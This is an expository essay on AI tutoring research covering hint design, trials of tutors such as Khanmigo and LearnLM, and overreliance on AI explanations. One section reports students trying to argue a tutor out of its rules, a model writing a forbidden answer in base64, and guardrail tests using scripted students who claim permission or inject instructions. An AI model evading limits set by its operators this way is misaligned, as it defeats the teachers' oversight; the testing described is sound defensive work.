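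On a test the next day, the students who had struggled first were better at explaining the concept and adapting it to a new problem, and about as good at calculating. The study compared whole classes, which may have differed to begin with. However, a later analysis co-written by Kapur covered 166 comparisons and found that students who struggled first scored an average of 0.36 standard deviations higher on questions about explaining and adapting concepts.

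More effort is not always better, though. In 2007 Kenneth Koedinger and Vincent Aleven named the "assistance dilemma", in which help that comes too early removes useful effort and help that comes too late leaves the learner stuck. *Exploring the Assistance Dilemma* compared complete worked examples, examples with errors to find and fix, problems with a tutor's help and problems with no help. The complete worked examples were the most efficient in students' time and mental effort.

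### From a first attempt to an unaided problem

A tutor first needs to estimate what the learner knows. An established method, Bayesian knowledge tracing, treats each skill as either learned or not, and updates the probability that the student has learned it after every answer. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a student has learned a skill, and that students who have learned it solve a problem 80% of the time, while those who haven't solve it 20% of the time. One right answer then raises the probability to 80%.

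*Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (Chung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that this method is too crude for programming. Students writing code rarely succeed on the first try, often because of a typing error, so the method would show them as never learning anything. The paper's tutor instead estimates students' starting level, their learning speed and the highest level they could reach with practice, using evidence that a language model finds in code edits and chat messages. Adding spaces to a line is weak evidence, while adding a check for invalid input counts as a serious attempt. The tutor then simulates many possible sequences of problems and uses the best one to set the difficulty of the next problem. In a trial with 770 students, this raised scores on an unaided exam by 0.15 standard deviations compared with a fixed sequence.

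Next, the tutor asks for an attempt and uses it to diagnose the learner's error. A wrong answer often fits several misunderstandings, so the tutor may need to ask a question to find out which one the learner has. It then gives the smallest hint that lets the learner move on. VanLehn (2007) describes a 1975 study by Wood and Middleton of young children learning to assemble a puzzle. The children learned most from tutors who gave them just enough information to continue. Three tutors relied almost entirely on showing the child the whole solution and asking the child to copy it, which Wood and Middleton called "disastrous".

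If a hint fails, the tutor moves to the next in a fixed series of stages, each giving slightly more help, and it withdraws help once the learner makes progress. It ends with a new problem that the learner has to solve alone, because someone who needed six hints to solve one problem may be unable to solve the next.

### Studying a lemma from an AI-written proof

OpenAI's Navier–Stokes manuscript relies on a lemma about pairs of integers. Let |k| = √(a² + b²) be the distance of the pair k = (a, b) from (0, 0). The lemma is that the sum of 1/|k|³ over all pairs except (0, 0) is finite. The following session about this lemma is invented.

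The tutor first checks that the learner knows two standard facts: the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit, and the sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … does not. The tutor then shows her the lemma without a proof and asks why it is true. She replies that 1 + 1/8 + 1/27 + … is finite, so the sum in the lemma must be finite too.

Her conclusion is right but her argument has a gap. She may have skipped a step she knows, or overlooked that many pairs lie at similar distances. To find out, the tutor asks whether the sum of 1/|k|² would also be finite. She says yes, because 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … is finite. Her answer is wrong and suggests that she is counting only one pair for each distance.

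The tutor can choose from eight levels of help. The table adapts the levels that Pisan (2026) designed for programming courses and described in *Teaching a Large Language Model Tutor to Withhold the Answer*.

| Level | Kind of help | Hint for the lemma |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Encouragement only | You have chosen a useful series to compare with. |
| 1 | Restate the problem | The sum has a term for every pair, not for every whole number. |
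| 2 | Point to the relevant idea | Think about how many pairs lie at roughly the same distance. |
| 3 | Ask about the next step | How many pairs lie on the edge of the square with corners (±1, ±1)? And with corners (±2, ±2)? |
| 4 | Describe the approach | Group the pairs into squares around (0, 0), limit the total for each square, then add the squares. |
| 5 | Solve a different problem | Take one term of 1, two of 1/2⁴, three of 1/3⁴ and so on. Group n adds up to n/n⁴ = 1/n³, so the whole sum is finite. |
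| 6 | Give an outline with gaps | Square n has … pairs, each at least … from (0, 0), so it adds at most … |
| 7 | Give the full solution | Square n has 8n pairs, each at least n from (0, 0), so it adds at most 8n/n³ = 8/n². The sum of 8/n² is finite. |

The tutor begins at level 1. The learner sees that she has left out terms but doesn't know what to do with them, and the level 2 hint doesn't help. At level 3 she draws the squares, counts 8 pairs and then 16, and works out that square n has 8n. The tutor stops giving hints. She multiplies 8n by 1/n³, gets 8/n² for each square, and recognises a series she knows converges.

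She has assumed that every pair on square n is exactly n from the centre, so the tutor asks how far away (1, 1) is. She answers about 1.41, and realises that a greater distance makes the term smaller, so 8/n² is still an upper limit. Then she goes back to her mistake about 1/|k|². No pair on square n is farther away than n√2, so each term is at least 1/(2n²) and the square adds at least 4/n. The sum over all the squares therefore grows without limit.

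The next day the tutor asks her, without giving any help, whether the sum of 1/|k|³ would still be finite for triples of whole numbers. It would be infinite, because the number of triples on the surface of a cube grows in proportion to n², so each cube adds an amount roughly proportional to 1/n. She has to rebuild the argument to discover this, since someone who had memorised the lemma would probably say the sum is finite.

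### Why instructions in a prompt are not enough

The simplest way to build such a tutor is to write its rules into a language model's prompt. OpenAI did this for ChatGPT's study mode, launched in 2025, instructing the model to guide students with questions and hints. Students could switch the mode off at any time. Anthropic and Google released similar modes that year.

Bailey (2026), in *AI Works in Education When It Makes Learning Harder, Not Easier*, recounts a trial with about 1,000 students in Turkey in which an unrestricted chatbot harmed learning, and a prompt that asked for hints instead of answers largely removed the harm. But Pisan argues that a single prompt has to make the tutor warm, accurate, inclined to ask questions and unwilling to reveal the answer, and that these aims conflict when a frustrated student keeps insisting. The model also reads the student's messages alongside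 its rules, so a student can try to argue it out of them. In logs from real use, one model agreed to write out the answer in base64, a code that disguises text as a string of letters and digits.

In Pisan's system, which supports two data structures courses, an ordinary program rather than the language model sets the highest level of help the tutor may give for each message. The program uses only stored records, such as what the student has mastered, and never reads the student's words, so students can't raise the limit by asking for more help. Students who have mastered less get a higher limit. A language model then writes the reply, another program removes any solution code, and a separate model checks risky replies without seeing the student's message. If a reply gives too much help, the first model may rewrite it once. Only an instructor can unlock full solutions.

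Pisan tested this guardrail (a mechanism that stops a tutor from handing over the answer) on four scripted students. One was honestly stuck, one demanded code, one claimed to have permission, and one tried to insert new instructions. Each test run exposed a subtler way the tutor helped too much, which Pisan fixed before the next run.

| Run | Replies to honest students that the checker sent back | Replies within the limit | Main faults the run exposed |
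|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 43% | 54%, or about 77% after correcting a scoring error | Fragments of solution code; limits too low for students fixing their own code |
| 2 | 43% | 96% | Invented references to course material |
| 3 | 0% | 96% | Naming the exact mistake in words |
| Final | 0% | 100% | None |

Run 3 shows that banning code achieves little by itself. If the tutor tells a student to replace "less than or equal" with "less than", its reply contains no code but leaves the student nothing to work out.

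Each run covered only about two dozen messages. A system that exceeded its limit in one message out of ten would still have about an 8% chance of completing such a run without a failure. Pisan had also made the repairs in response to the same scripts, so new students might find other weaknesses. No real students took part, and Pisan claims no effect on learning.

A tutor for proofs would be harder to control, because a program can recognise a block of C++ code but can't easily tell that the sentence "square n has 8n pairs" gives away most of the lemma. Pisan acknowledges that the code detector misses solutions in plain prose. A proof tutor would therefore depend more on the model that checks replies, which can also make mistakes.

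### When the learner stays stuck

A rule against giving answers does not specify what the tutor should do instead. In *Examining Variation in How Guided AI Tutors Resolve Student Impasses*, Ahtisham, Vanacore and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.6 to respond as a tutor at 150 moments when chemistry students were stuck. It gave a direct answer about half the time. When they also told it to guide the student rather than give the answer, it asked a follow-up question all 150 times and never gave a partial answer or a hint. The instruction prevented direct answers, but the study tested only single replies, and most of the students were not trying to get the tutor to give them the answer.

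In one case, a cobalt sample contained two kinds of atom with different masses, and a student thought the average atomic mass was greater than both. The model with the extra instruction asked the student to express the fraction of each kind of atom in terms of x. The tutor the students had actually used, which had a much more detailed prompt, corrected the misunderstanding by explaining that an average must lie between the two masses. It then asked how to use this fact, leaving the calculation to the student.

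That tutor varied its replies far more, but it too sometimes kept asking questions after they had failed to help, although its prompt called for increasingly specific hints. Ahtisham and colleagues analysed 1,260 real sessions with it and found that a stuck student's next answer was completely correct 39.7% of the time on the first stuck turn and 18.8% by the sixth or later. They also estimated how much this rate differed when the tutor's reply included a particular kind of help.

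| Tutor's reply | Difference on the first stuck turn | Difference on the fourth |
|---|---|---|
| Asks a question from its script | +20 percentage points | +3 |
| Asks a follow-up question | +15 | +3 |
| Addresses the student's error | +5 | +12 |

After a scripted question failed, asking another led to a correct answer 28.1% of the time, compared with 39.8% when the tutor addressed the error instead. These figures support switching from questions to more direct help after one or two failures. But the replies weren't randomly assigned, and students who are still stuck on the fourth turn may differ from those who recover sooner. A correct next answer also doesn't show that the student learned anything, since a strong enough hint would produce one.

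### Building the tutor around errors

Many AI tutors sit in a panel beside the exercise and wait for questions, but students often don't ask any. In a trial of Khan Academy's tutor Khanmigo, the median student used it in only 17% of the sessions in which they made mistakes. *Turning Errors into Successes* (Asher, Cao and Carvalho, 2026) cites this figure as a reason for a tutor that steps in after every error.

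One tutor taught adults to write equations for fences. The learner first submitted an equation, which an ordinary program checked. If it was wrong, a language model asked questions about smaller parts of the problem until the learner corrected it. For example, one participant left out a whole side of a yard because that side had a 10-foot gate. The tutor asked whether the gate took up the entire side, and the participant then subtracted only the 10 feet. After six unsuccessful replies, the tutor gave the answer and explained it.

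Asher and colleagues tested the design on 400 people, whom they randomly assigned to four kinds of feedback.

| Feedback after each attempt | Score on questions like those practised | Practice time |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer only | 41% | 6.8 minutes |
| Correct answer and a standard explanation | 48% | 6.8 minutes |
| The same, plus an AI explanation of the person's own error | 42% | 7.3 minutes |
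| Guiding questions from the AI tutor | 54% | 13.3 minutes |

Participants corrected 64% of their errors with the tutor's help. They scored 0.24 standard deviations higher than the two groups that received explanations, although the researchers had predicted no benefit. They also found the session less frustrating. Adding an explanation of the person's own error produced no detectable gain, so tailoring an explanation may matter less than having the learner repair the mistake.

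The evidence for better learning is modest. The difference was barely statistically significant (p = 0.048), and the tutor's advantage over the standard explanation alone was six percentage points. That advantage did not extend to questions beyond the practised skills. Everyone took the test immediately after practising, and people with the tutor had practised for almost twice as long. Asher and colleagues acknowledge that the others might have done as well if they had spent the extra time on more problems.

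### Giving beginners something to work with

Questions only help learners who know enough to answer them. Someone who has never met an infinite series could not use the first few hints about the lemma, but a worked example at level 5 would give her a method to imitate. *Exploring the Assistance Dilemma* cites many earlier studies in which worked examples helped learners, particularly beginners, because they take less mental effort than solving problems. Its own experiment found no sign that beginners gained more from worked examples than other students did, so a tutor should not decide whether to show one from an estimate of prior knowledge alone.

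This is consistent with the research on productive failure, in which students always receive instruction after they struggle. Kapur and Roll also say that a suitable task must let students make some progress with what they already know. They recommend the method for a few central concepts each term and find no advantage for routine procedures. *From problem-solving to sensemaking* (2021) analysed 118 comparisons and found that adding support during the initial struggle made no reliable difference to what students learned from the later instruction. A learner may therefore not need many hints during a first attempt, as long as the tutor eventually teaches whatever the learner did not work out.

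A tutor that holds back too long may lose the learner. In the chemistry study, a fifth of the sessions ended within ten student messages and before any calculation. When these students reached the planning stage, 60% of their next turns went back to basic concepts, compared with 18% for students who got as far as calculating. The tutor's script controlled these steps, so the tutor kept returning to questions the students could not answer. These students may have left for other reasons, but Pisan also warns that students who find a tutor too strict will go back to an unrestricted chatbot. Pisan's tests therefore count both refusing honest requests for help and giving away the answer as failures.

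## What trials of AI tutors found

Researchers can use scripted students to test whether an AI tutor gives away answers, but they need real students to measure whether it teaches. They have run randomised trials in schools and universities, where chance decides which students get the tutor. The results range from clear harm to gains far larger than those from most changes in teaching.

### The main trials

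The trial in Turkey that Bailey recounts is the best-known case of harm. Bastani, Bastani and colleagues studied nearly a thousand high school students learning mathematics (*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, 2024). According to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*, the trial took place in autumn 2023 and involved about fifty classes and four 90-minute sessions. Some students practised without AI, some with an ordinary chat version of GPT-4, and some with a version that gave hints written by teachers. All then took an exam without AI. Compared with students who practised without AI, those who used the ordinary version earned grades 48% higher in practice but 17% lower in the exam. Those who used the hint-giving version earned grades 127% higher in practice and about the same in the exam.

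At Harvard, 194 physics students studied one topic with an AI tutor and another in an active-learning class, where students spend much of their time solving problems instead of listening. The class had experienced instructors, and the tutor's developers followed the same teaching principles. Kestin, Miller and colleagues (2024) report in *AI Tutoring Outperforms Active Learning* that students learned more than twice as much with the tutor, in less time. A secondary account on the website Live in the Future puts the advantage at 0.73 to 1.3 standard deviations and the times at 49 minutes with the tutor and 60 in class. Even the lower figure would move an average student ahead of about three quarters of the class.

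Google tested its teaching model LearnLM with Eedi, which runs a mathematics platform. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (LearnLM Team, 2025) reports a trial with 165 students aged 13 to 15 at five British schools. When a student got the first question of a unit wrong, the platform offered either a hint written in advance or a chat with a tutor. In the chats, either a human tutor wrote the messages, or LearnLM drafted them and a human tutor approved, edited or replaced each one. Students answered the first question of the next unit correctly 66.2% of the time after a chat with the supervised LearnLM, 60.7% after a chat with a human tutor alone and 56.2% after a hint. LearnLM's advantage over human tutors could plausibly be anywhere from −1.4 to 12.4 percentage points, so the trial does not rule out that the two were equally good.

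In *One Click Away*, Oreopoulos and Low (2026) followed students at 18 middle schools in Tennessee for two years. Randomly assigned students used the Khan Academy website and its AI tutor, Khanmigo, during their daily remedial mathematics sessions. These students gained 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations a year, enough to move an average student from the 50th percentile to about the 53rd.

*Making AI Tutoring Productive* (Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial with more than 6,000 students in the same Tennessee school district, who spent a class period on a practice platform in March 2026. Random assignment determined whether the platform included an AI tutor that avoided giving answers, and whether students had to answer three questions in a row correctly before moving on, a requirement the researchers call "mastery". About a week later, students took a short test on one topic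 they had practised and one they had not. Among students under the mastery rule, those with the AI tutor scored about three percentage points higher on the question matching the first practised exercise, a difference that was only marginally significant, and no better on the corresponding unpractised question.

A general chatbot can also help students learn. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to learn about blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing and write an essay on it. About half could use AI. That group scored 0.28 SD higher than the rest on a test without AI straight afterwards, and 0.21 SD higher a week later, although the later difference could be chance (p = 0.068). Students with AI access broke the rules of the immediate test more often. Excluding the students who admitted breaking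 them reduces the immediate gain to 0.15 SD, while nobody broke the rules in the test a week later.

| Trial and comparison | With AI help, or just after it | Later, without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Bastani and colleagues: ordinary GPT-4 against no AI | Grades 48% higher | Grades 17% lower |
| Bastani and colleagues: GPT-4 with hints against no AI | Grades 127% higher | About the same |
| Kestin and colleagues: AI tutor against an active-learning class | No separate practice score | More than twice the gain |
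| LearnLM Team: supervised LearnLM against a human tutor | Same question again: 93.0% against 91.2% | Next unit: 66.2% against 60.7% |
| Oreopoulos and Low: Khan Academy with Khanmigo against usual sessions | No separate practice score | 0.06 to 0.08 SD higher per year |
| Oreopoulos and colleagues: AI tutor against the same platform without it, both with mastery | Fewer questions completed, but more of them correct | About 3 points higher on the practised question |
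| Contractor and Reyes: any AI tool against none | Essay rated 0.34 SD higher | Essay rated 0.24 SD higher a week later |

### Why a practice score cannot replace a test

A score earned with AI help measures what the student and the AI can do together. Suppose a student who could solve four out of ten problems alone solves nine with a chatbot. She may have learned to solve the other five or copied the answers, and only a test without the chatbot can show which.

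The Turkish students with ordinary GPT-4 mostly seem to have used it as what Bastani and colleagues call a "crutch" during practice. According to Knowledge at Wharton, students who had AI help were too optimistic about what they had learned, so asking them would not have revealed the problem. The hint-giving version is harder to explain, because its users did best during practice and still learned no more than students who had worked alone. Perhaps the hints got them past each obstacle without preparing them to get past the next one alone. This seems more likely than the suggestion by Oreopoulos and colleagues that students may have lost interest once they realised it would not give them answers, because students who had lost interest would be unlikely to have more than doubled their practice grades.

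In the British trial, the advantage of human tutoring over written hints was much smaller on a new question than on the one students had just got wrong. Students who had chatted with a human tutor corrected their original answer 91.2% of the time, compared with 65.4% of those who had read a hint, a difference of almost 26 percentage points. On the first question of the next unit, the difference was 4.5 points. Judging tutoring by the corrected answers would have greatly overestimated how much students could carry forward.

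Success in practice can be a misleading sign of learning even when no AI is involved. In the Tennessee experiment, the mastery rule made students 28.7 percentage points more likely to get three questions in a row right, but by itself it produced no clear gain on the test a week later. Some of those students may have improved only briefly, while others may have kept trying until they got three easy questions or lucky guesses in a row.

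### What the students were compared with

The measured benefit of an AI tutor depends on what it is compared with. In the British trial, supervised LearnLM was 10 percentage points better than a written hint but only 5.5 points better than a human tutor. A trial that compared it only with hints would have found nearly twice the benefit of one that compared it only with human tutors.

AI tutors can outperform ordinary study most easily, because they may come with extra exercises, feedback and attention. *Evaluating AI Tutoring at the Speed of Innovation* (2026) compared the Medly platform with students' usual revision for science GCSEs, the exams that English students take at about 16. Students assigned to Medly scored 0.33 standard deviations higher. But of the 929 students who took the first test, only 644 took the last one, and the dropout rate was higher in the comparison group (33.2%)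 than in the Medly group (27.7%). If the students who dropped out of the two groups differed in ability or effort, that may explain some of the gain.

Students in the Khanmigo trial received Khan Academy's exercises as well as the AI tutor. Oreopoulos and Low note that the gains resemble those from Khan Academy without AI, so the tutor may have added little. Oreopoulos and colleagues instead gave everyone the same platform and varied only the AI, so their effect of three percentage points is better evidence about the tutor itself than the larger effects in several other trials.

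Kestin and colleagues compared their AI tutor with active-learning classes, which usually teach well, so the tutor's advantage is impressive. Part of it may come from letting students work at their own pace, which a good textbook also allows but a class does not. They recommend AI tutors for students' first serious encounter with new material. The Harvard Gazette's *Professor tailored AI tutor to physics course. Engagement doubled* (2024) reports that they want to keep class time for advanced problems, projects and group work. Their trial did not test whether an AI tutor could teach those too.

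*StudentBench* (2026) found that AI and human tutoring led to equivalent gains for students preparing for the GRE, an admissions test for graduate schools. The study also included a group without tutoring, which such a comparison needs because two ineffective tutors would also produce equal results. Gains counted as equivalent if they differed by less than 0.25 standard deviations, so either kind of tutor could still have a useful advantage.

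### How closely the test matched the lesson

A gain can look much larger on a test of the day's lesson than on a broad exam. If a tutor raises students' scores by 20 percentage points on topics that make up a tenth of an exam, their total rises by only two points. This is one reason not to conclude that the Harvard tutor was ten times as good as Khanmigo. Harvard's students answered questions about one lesson, while Oreopoulos and Low measured progress in mathematics against national norms.

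Contractor and Reyes cite a review of 747 randomised trials in education in which the median effect on standardised tests was 0.10 SD. Khanmigo's yearly effect is somewhat below that median. They also combined 14 experiments on AI and learning, excluding their own, and found an average effect of 0.19 SD, with a plausible range of 0.08 to 0.29. The experiments differ so much in their tests and comparisons that a school could not use this average to predict a particular tutor's effect.

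A narrow test also encourages teaching to the test. StudentBench kept the final test from the AI tutors and told them not to guess its contents. Oreopoulos and colleagues instead included topics that students had not practised. Students with and without the AI tutor did equally well on these topics, which suggests that the groups were similar to begin with, and that whatever the tutor taught was specific to the exercise and did not improve students' mathematics in general.

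### Tutors that students barely used

*Access is Not Enough* (Robinson, Gormley and colleagues, 2026) reports two trials in which many students never used the AI reading tutor they were given. The trials included about 350 elementary school students, whose schools had set aside at least two half-hour sessions a week for the tutor. Among students who were supposed to work on the platform alone, only 60.7% in one district and 53.3% in the other ever used it. Weekly use averaged over all these students was about two minutes in one district and five in the other. The provider says benefits typically begin at 30 minutes a week.

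Other students were randomly assigned an adult or older pupil who encouraged them, chatted with them and fixed technical problems but did not teach reading. This support added one minute of use a week in one district and about four in the other, or roughly 22 and 98 minutes over the whole study, and reading scores did not improve.

Every student in these trials had access to the AI and only the human support varied, so the trials could not have measured the AI's effect even if students had used it constantly. They do show that students can have access to a tutor and hardly use it. Carly Robinson told Chalkbeat (*Research on AI tutoring ran into a problem*, 2026), "We never really got close enough to the dosage needed to find out." The students who did use the tutor tended to be stronger readers, so a school that only made it available might help them more than the students who needed it most.

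Khanmigo had a similar but milder problem. Nearly all students (96%) tried it, but the median student sent it a message on only a third of the days they practised. Most messages were bare answers or clicks on suggested prompts. Chalkbeat reports that many students wrote about something else or tried to persuade the tutor to give them the answer.

Oreopoulos and Low estimate that a full year of active participation would have raised scores by 0.14 SD. Sal Khan, who founded Khan Academy, wrote in *What I found compelling in a new randomized trial of Khan Academy* that he wants to focus on this number. It is relevant to a school that can get its students to participate, but a school that can only provide accounts should expect a gain closer to 0.07 SD. Neither figure separates the effect of the AI tutor from that of the rest of Khan Academy.

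The mastery rule was partly meant to give students a reason to use the tutor. A student who copies one answer still has to solve the next question, so she has some incentive to understand the explanation. With the tutor, students spent about 1.6 minutes longer per question in the first exercise and completed about one fewer question, but after a mistake they were more likely to get the next attempt right. This improvement was larger under the mastery rule, so the rule may have made the tutor's help more useful, even though it had little effect without the tutor.

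### How students used the tutor

Students who open the tutor can still use it in ways that teach them little. Contractor and Reyes read their students' conversations and found that 9% of the AI users had mainly got the AI to do the work for them. These students' first essays, written with AI, were rated 1.50 SD above those of students without AI, but 0.14 SD below a week later, when everyone wrote alone. Students who had mainly asked for explanations wrote first essays only slightly better than the comparison group's, but kept most of their advantage on the knowledge test. The first group probably contained only about six people, and they had chosen how to use the AI, like the developers in Shen and Tamkin's coding trial.

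Stronger evidence comes from experiments that randomly assign instructions or restrictions for using the same AI. Contractor and Reyes found six of these. In four, steering learners towards explanations and their own effort raised later test scores, by between 0.13 and 0.78 SD. In Turkey, students who used the hint-giving version scored 0.18 SD higher than those who used the ordinary one, but no higher than those who practised without AI. The other two experiments showed no benefit. In one of them, written advice led learners to paste fewer questions into the chatbot but did not raise their exam scores.

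*Beyond Access* (Amanlou, Amou-Jafari and colleagues, 2026), a small study of a statistics course at the University of Tehran, seems to support the same conclusion, but its design is much weaker. It divided students into three groups, which had no AI, unrestricted AI, or AI with training in how to ask for reasons and hints (the guided group). In the last week of practice, the unrestricted group averaged 66 out of 100 and the other two groups averaged 52. On that week's quiz, which students took without AI, the guided group averaged 73, the unrestricted group 57 and the group without AI 50. In the final exam two weeks later, the guided group averaged 70 and the other two groups 56, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.185).

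The researchers balanced the groups by hand, using scores from the first week, rather than assigning students at random. They then read the students' chats and moved two students from the unrestricted group to the guided group because they behaved like guided students, and moved two others in the opposite direction. Only 37 students remained in the final analysis. If, for example, the two who joined the guided group scored 90 on the final exam and the two who left it scored 40, the exchange alone would create a gap of almost 17 points between groups of twelve, more than the 14 that the study found.

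Amanlou and colleagues made these moves before they looked at the later scores, so they did not choose them to improve the result. But a student who asks for reasons without any training may be more curious or better prepared, and would probably have done well with any tutor, or without one. The researchers therefore describe their findings as associations and call for larger randomised studies. Their study gives a reason to test this kind of training, but it is not evidence that the training works.

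### Tutors with a supervisor

The British results came from LearnLM and its human supervisors working together. The 17 human tutors approved about three quarters of LearnLM's 3,617 draft messages with no changes or a change of one or two characters. The most common reason for an edit (44.3% of edits) was pace, because LearnLM tended to keep asking questions after a student had lost patience. Ahtisham and colleagues found the same fault in chemistry tutors. Without supervision, students would have received those messages, and more students might have given up.

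Supervising LearnLM also helped the tutors. Several said they had learned better questions from its drafts, and most of the tutors valued being able to help several students at once. If one person can supervise many conversations, schools could keep much of the protection that supervision provides at a lower cost. The trial did not measure how many conversations a tutor can follow before starting to miss errors.

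### Few tests of lasting or transferable learning

*Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* (Adak, Hazra and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 88 studies of tutors based on language models. Of the 88, 77 evaluated the quality of the teaching, for instance by rating the tutor's replies. Only 10 measured what people learned, and only one met the review's strict standard for testing either delayed retention or transfer to new problems. Adak and colleagues stress that these counts are not failure rates, because many of the studies dealt with a component of a tutor and included no claim that anyone had learned from it. But the counts show that little research supports claims about lasting learning.

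In the study by Contractor and Reyes, the scores of students without AI fell from 57% on the first test to 50% on the second, a week later. The advantage of students with AI access fell from 7.2 percentage points to 3.9, though this drop could be chance. A week is a short delay, and these results don't show whether any advantage would remain after a year.

The trials' use of older models may also limit what they can show. Bastani and colleagues used GPT-4, and Contractor and Reyes gave students accounts with GPT-4o. Newer models have since surpassed both. A newer model would probably make fewer mistakes and explain things better, but it would also give students more reliable answers to copy, so better models might not lead to more learning.

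### Settled material

All these trials covered material that people had already explained in textbooks and taught many times, such as school mathematics, introductory physics, reading or the basics of gene editing. The trials therefore do not show that an AI can teach a result that only a machine has found.

The tutors benefited directly from this human knowledge. In Turkey, teachers wrote the hints. In Britain, LearnLM received explanations of the misconception behind each student's wrong answer. The supervisors knew enough mathematics to judge its messages, and a later review found only five factual errors. Pardos and Bhandari tested hints from ChatGPT in *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help*. They expected automatically produced tutors to work in subjects where language models score highly on tests, but such a test may not exist for a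 new discovery.

The small chess study by Schut and colleagues comes closer to the harder problem because its players studied ideas that AlphaZero had found by itself. However, no tutor explained those ideas to them.

An AI tutor for the Riemann proof would have to explain an argument that no teacher has taught, to students whose likely mistakes nobody has catalogued. A supervisor who did not understand the argument might approve a well-worded mistake in the tutor's explanation. An examiner who had learned the proof from the same tutor would give full marks to a student who repeated that mistake.

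## Telling understanding from trust in the explainer

If a student and her examiner have learned from the same AI tutor, their agreement may only show that both believed the tutor. An explanation can make people more willing to accept a result, and more confident that they understand it, without making them better at judging whether it is correct. Most of the evidence on this comes from experiments in which an AI system advises people on a decision. The researchers know the right answers, so they can count how often people accept good and bad advice.

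Suppose someone makes 100 yes-or-no decisions with advice from an AI system that is right 80 times. The numbers below are invented.

| | No explanation | Persuasive explanation | Explanation she can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right advice accepted | 60 of 80 (75%) | 68 of 80 (85%) | 68 of 80 (85%) |
| Wrong advice accepted | 8 of 20 (40%) | 10 of 20 (50%) | 4 of 20 (20%) |
| All advice accepted | 68 | 78 | 72 |
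| Gap between the two rates | 35 points | 35 points | 65 points |
| Correct decisions | 72 | 78 | 84 |

The persuasive explanation raises her acceptance of right and wrong advice by the same ten points, so she is no better at telling them apart. She still makes six more correct decisions, because most of the extra advice she accepts is right. If the AI were right only half the time, the same increase in acceptance would gain her five correct decisions and lose her five. As it is, she could match the AI's score of 80 by accepting all its advice unread, and only the explanation she can check takes her past that score.

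### Feeling able to explain something

In 2002 the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil described the "illusion of explanatory depth", people's belief that they can explain how something works in more detail than they really can. *Understanding, fast and shallow* (Gaviria and Corredor, 2024) describes the procedure. Participants learned a seven-point scale, with examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding, and rated how well they understood 48 things, such as a zipper and a can opener. They then wrote step-by-step explanations of how four of these things work, answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, read an expert's explanation and rated their understanding again.

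People rated their understanding lower after they had tried to explain how something works. A later calculation from two of the original studies puts the drop at about half a standard deviation. People overestimated their knowledge of mechanisms more than their knowledge of facts, film plots or procedures such as cooking pasta. Someone asked to name a capital city finds out at once whether she knows it, but someone asked how a zipper works may mistake knowing how to use it for knowing how the slider locks the teeth together. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* discusses this confusion. Even graduates overestimate their ability to explain topics from their own field.

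Meyers, Gretton and colleagues (2023) found in *Broad effects of shallow understanding* that trying to explain a zipper lowered people's ratings of how well they understood both zippers and the formation of snow. A failed explanation may therefore make people more modest in general without showing them what they are missing, although psychologists usually assume that explaining something reveals the gaps in a person's knowledge of it.

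None of these experiments involved AI, but a person who has just read a fluent AI explanation resembles a participant who has not yet tried to put her understanding on paper, because she has recognised every step without producing any of them herself. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* suggests that search engines and AI systems strengthen the illusion, because people may believe they know whatever they can easily look up.

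### Explanations of right and wrong advice

Many early studies reported that people made better decisions when an AI system explained its advice. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) points out that in the studies it reviewed, the AI would have done better without the person. In one, people trying to spot fake hotel reviews were right 51.1% of the time alone and 74.6% with the AI's help, while the AI alone was right 87% of the time. Participants could have improved that much simply by agreeing with the AI more often.

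Bansal and colleagues therefore chose tasks on which people and the AI were about equally accurate. They recruited 1,626 people online, who either judged whether beer or book reviews were positive or answered logic questions from the American law-school admission test. Everyone with AI help saw a recommendation and the AI's confidence in it. Some also saw an explanation, either highlighted words in the review or a short argument for the recommended answer.

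On all three tasks, people with AI help did better than either people or the AI alone, but explanations added no significant improvement overall. For beer reviews, people scored 82% alone and the AI scored 84%. Together they scored 89% when people saw the AI's confidence figure and 88% when they also saw an explanation. Explaining the recommended answer made people more accurate when the AI was right, but less accurate on the beer reviews and the law questions when it was wrong.

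The book reviews were an exception, since explanations there improved accuracy by about 5% even when the AI was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most people could see the AI's mistakes on this task and learned to rely on it less. The researchers told participants after each decision whether it was correct, feedback that readers of a new scientific explanation rarely get.

The law questions were also used to test misleading explanations. No automated method could produce reasonable arguments, so one of the researchers wrote supporting arguments for the answers, including wrong ones, in a uniform style. When the AI recommended a wrong answer, participants read a competent argument for it. In a 2024 experiment by Valdemar Danry and colleagues, 1,192 people rated how far they believed news headlines. Deceptive AI explanations increased belief in false headlines more than an incorrect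 label alone did. People found explanations less credible when the reasons did not support the conclusion, so examining the logic gives readers some protection, though only against poorly reasoned explanations.

### When people bother to check

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, dispute the idea that explanations inevitably make people too trusting. They argue that people weigh the effort of checking against what they gain from checking. If checking an explanation takes as much work as solving the problem, many people will accept the answer.

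They tested this in five experiments with 731 people, who had to say which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested the right exit 80% of the time, and some participants also saw its route highlighted. The route to a wrong exit always passed through a wall, so participants who saw it could reject the suggestion by following the route to that point, without solving the maze.

The highlighted route made no clear difference to overreliance (accepting the AI's answer when it is wrong) on mazes of 10 by 10 and 25 by 25 squares, but reduced it on mazes of 50 by 50, which were hard to solve alone. Written directions, such as "left, up, right", gave the same route but helped no more than no explanation, because participants had to trace each direction on the maze.

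In a small exploratory test, the researchers coloured the route blue from the point where it crossed a wall, and none of the 15 participants accepted a wrong exit. Each saw only a few wrong suggestions, so the true acceptance rate may not be zero. People also accepted fewer wrong answers when they earned 50 cents per solved maze than when they earned one cent.

Mazes suit this method unusually well because anyone can see when a line crosses a wall. Mistakes in an explanation of a medical diagnosis are seldom so easy to see. Noticing a crossed wall also takes less understanding than solving the maze, since it shows only that the suggested route is wrong.

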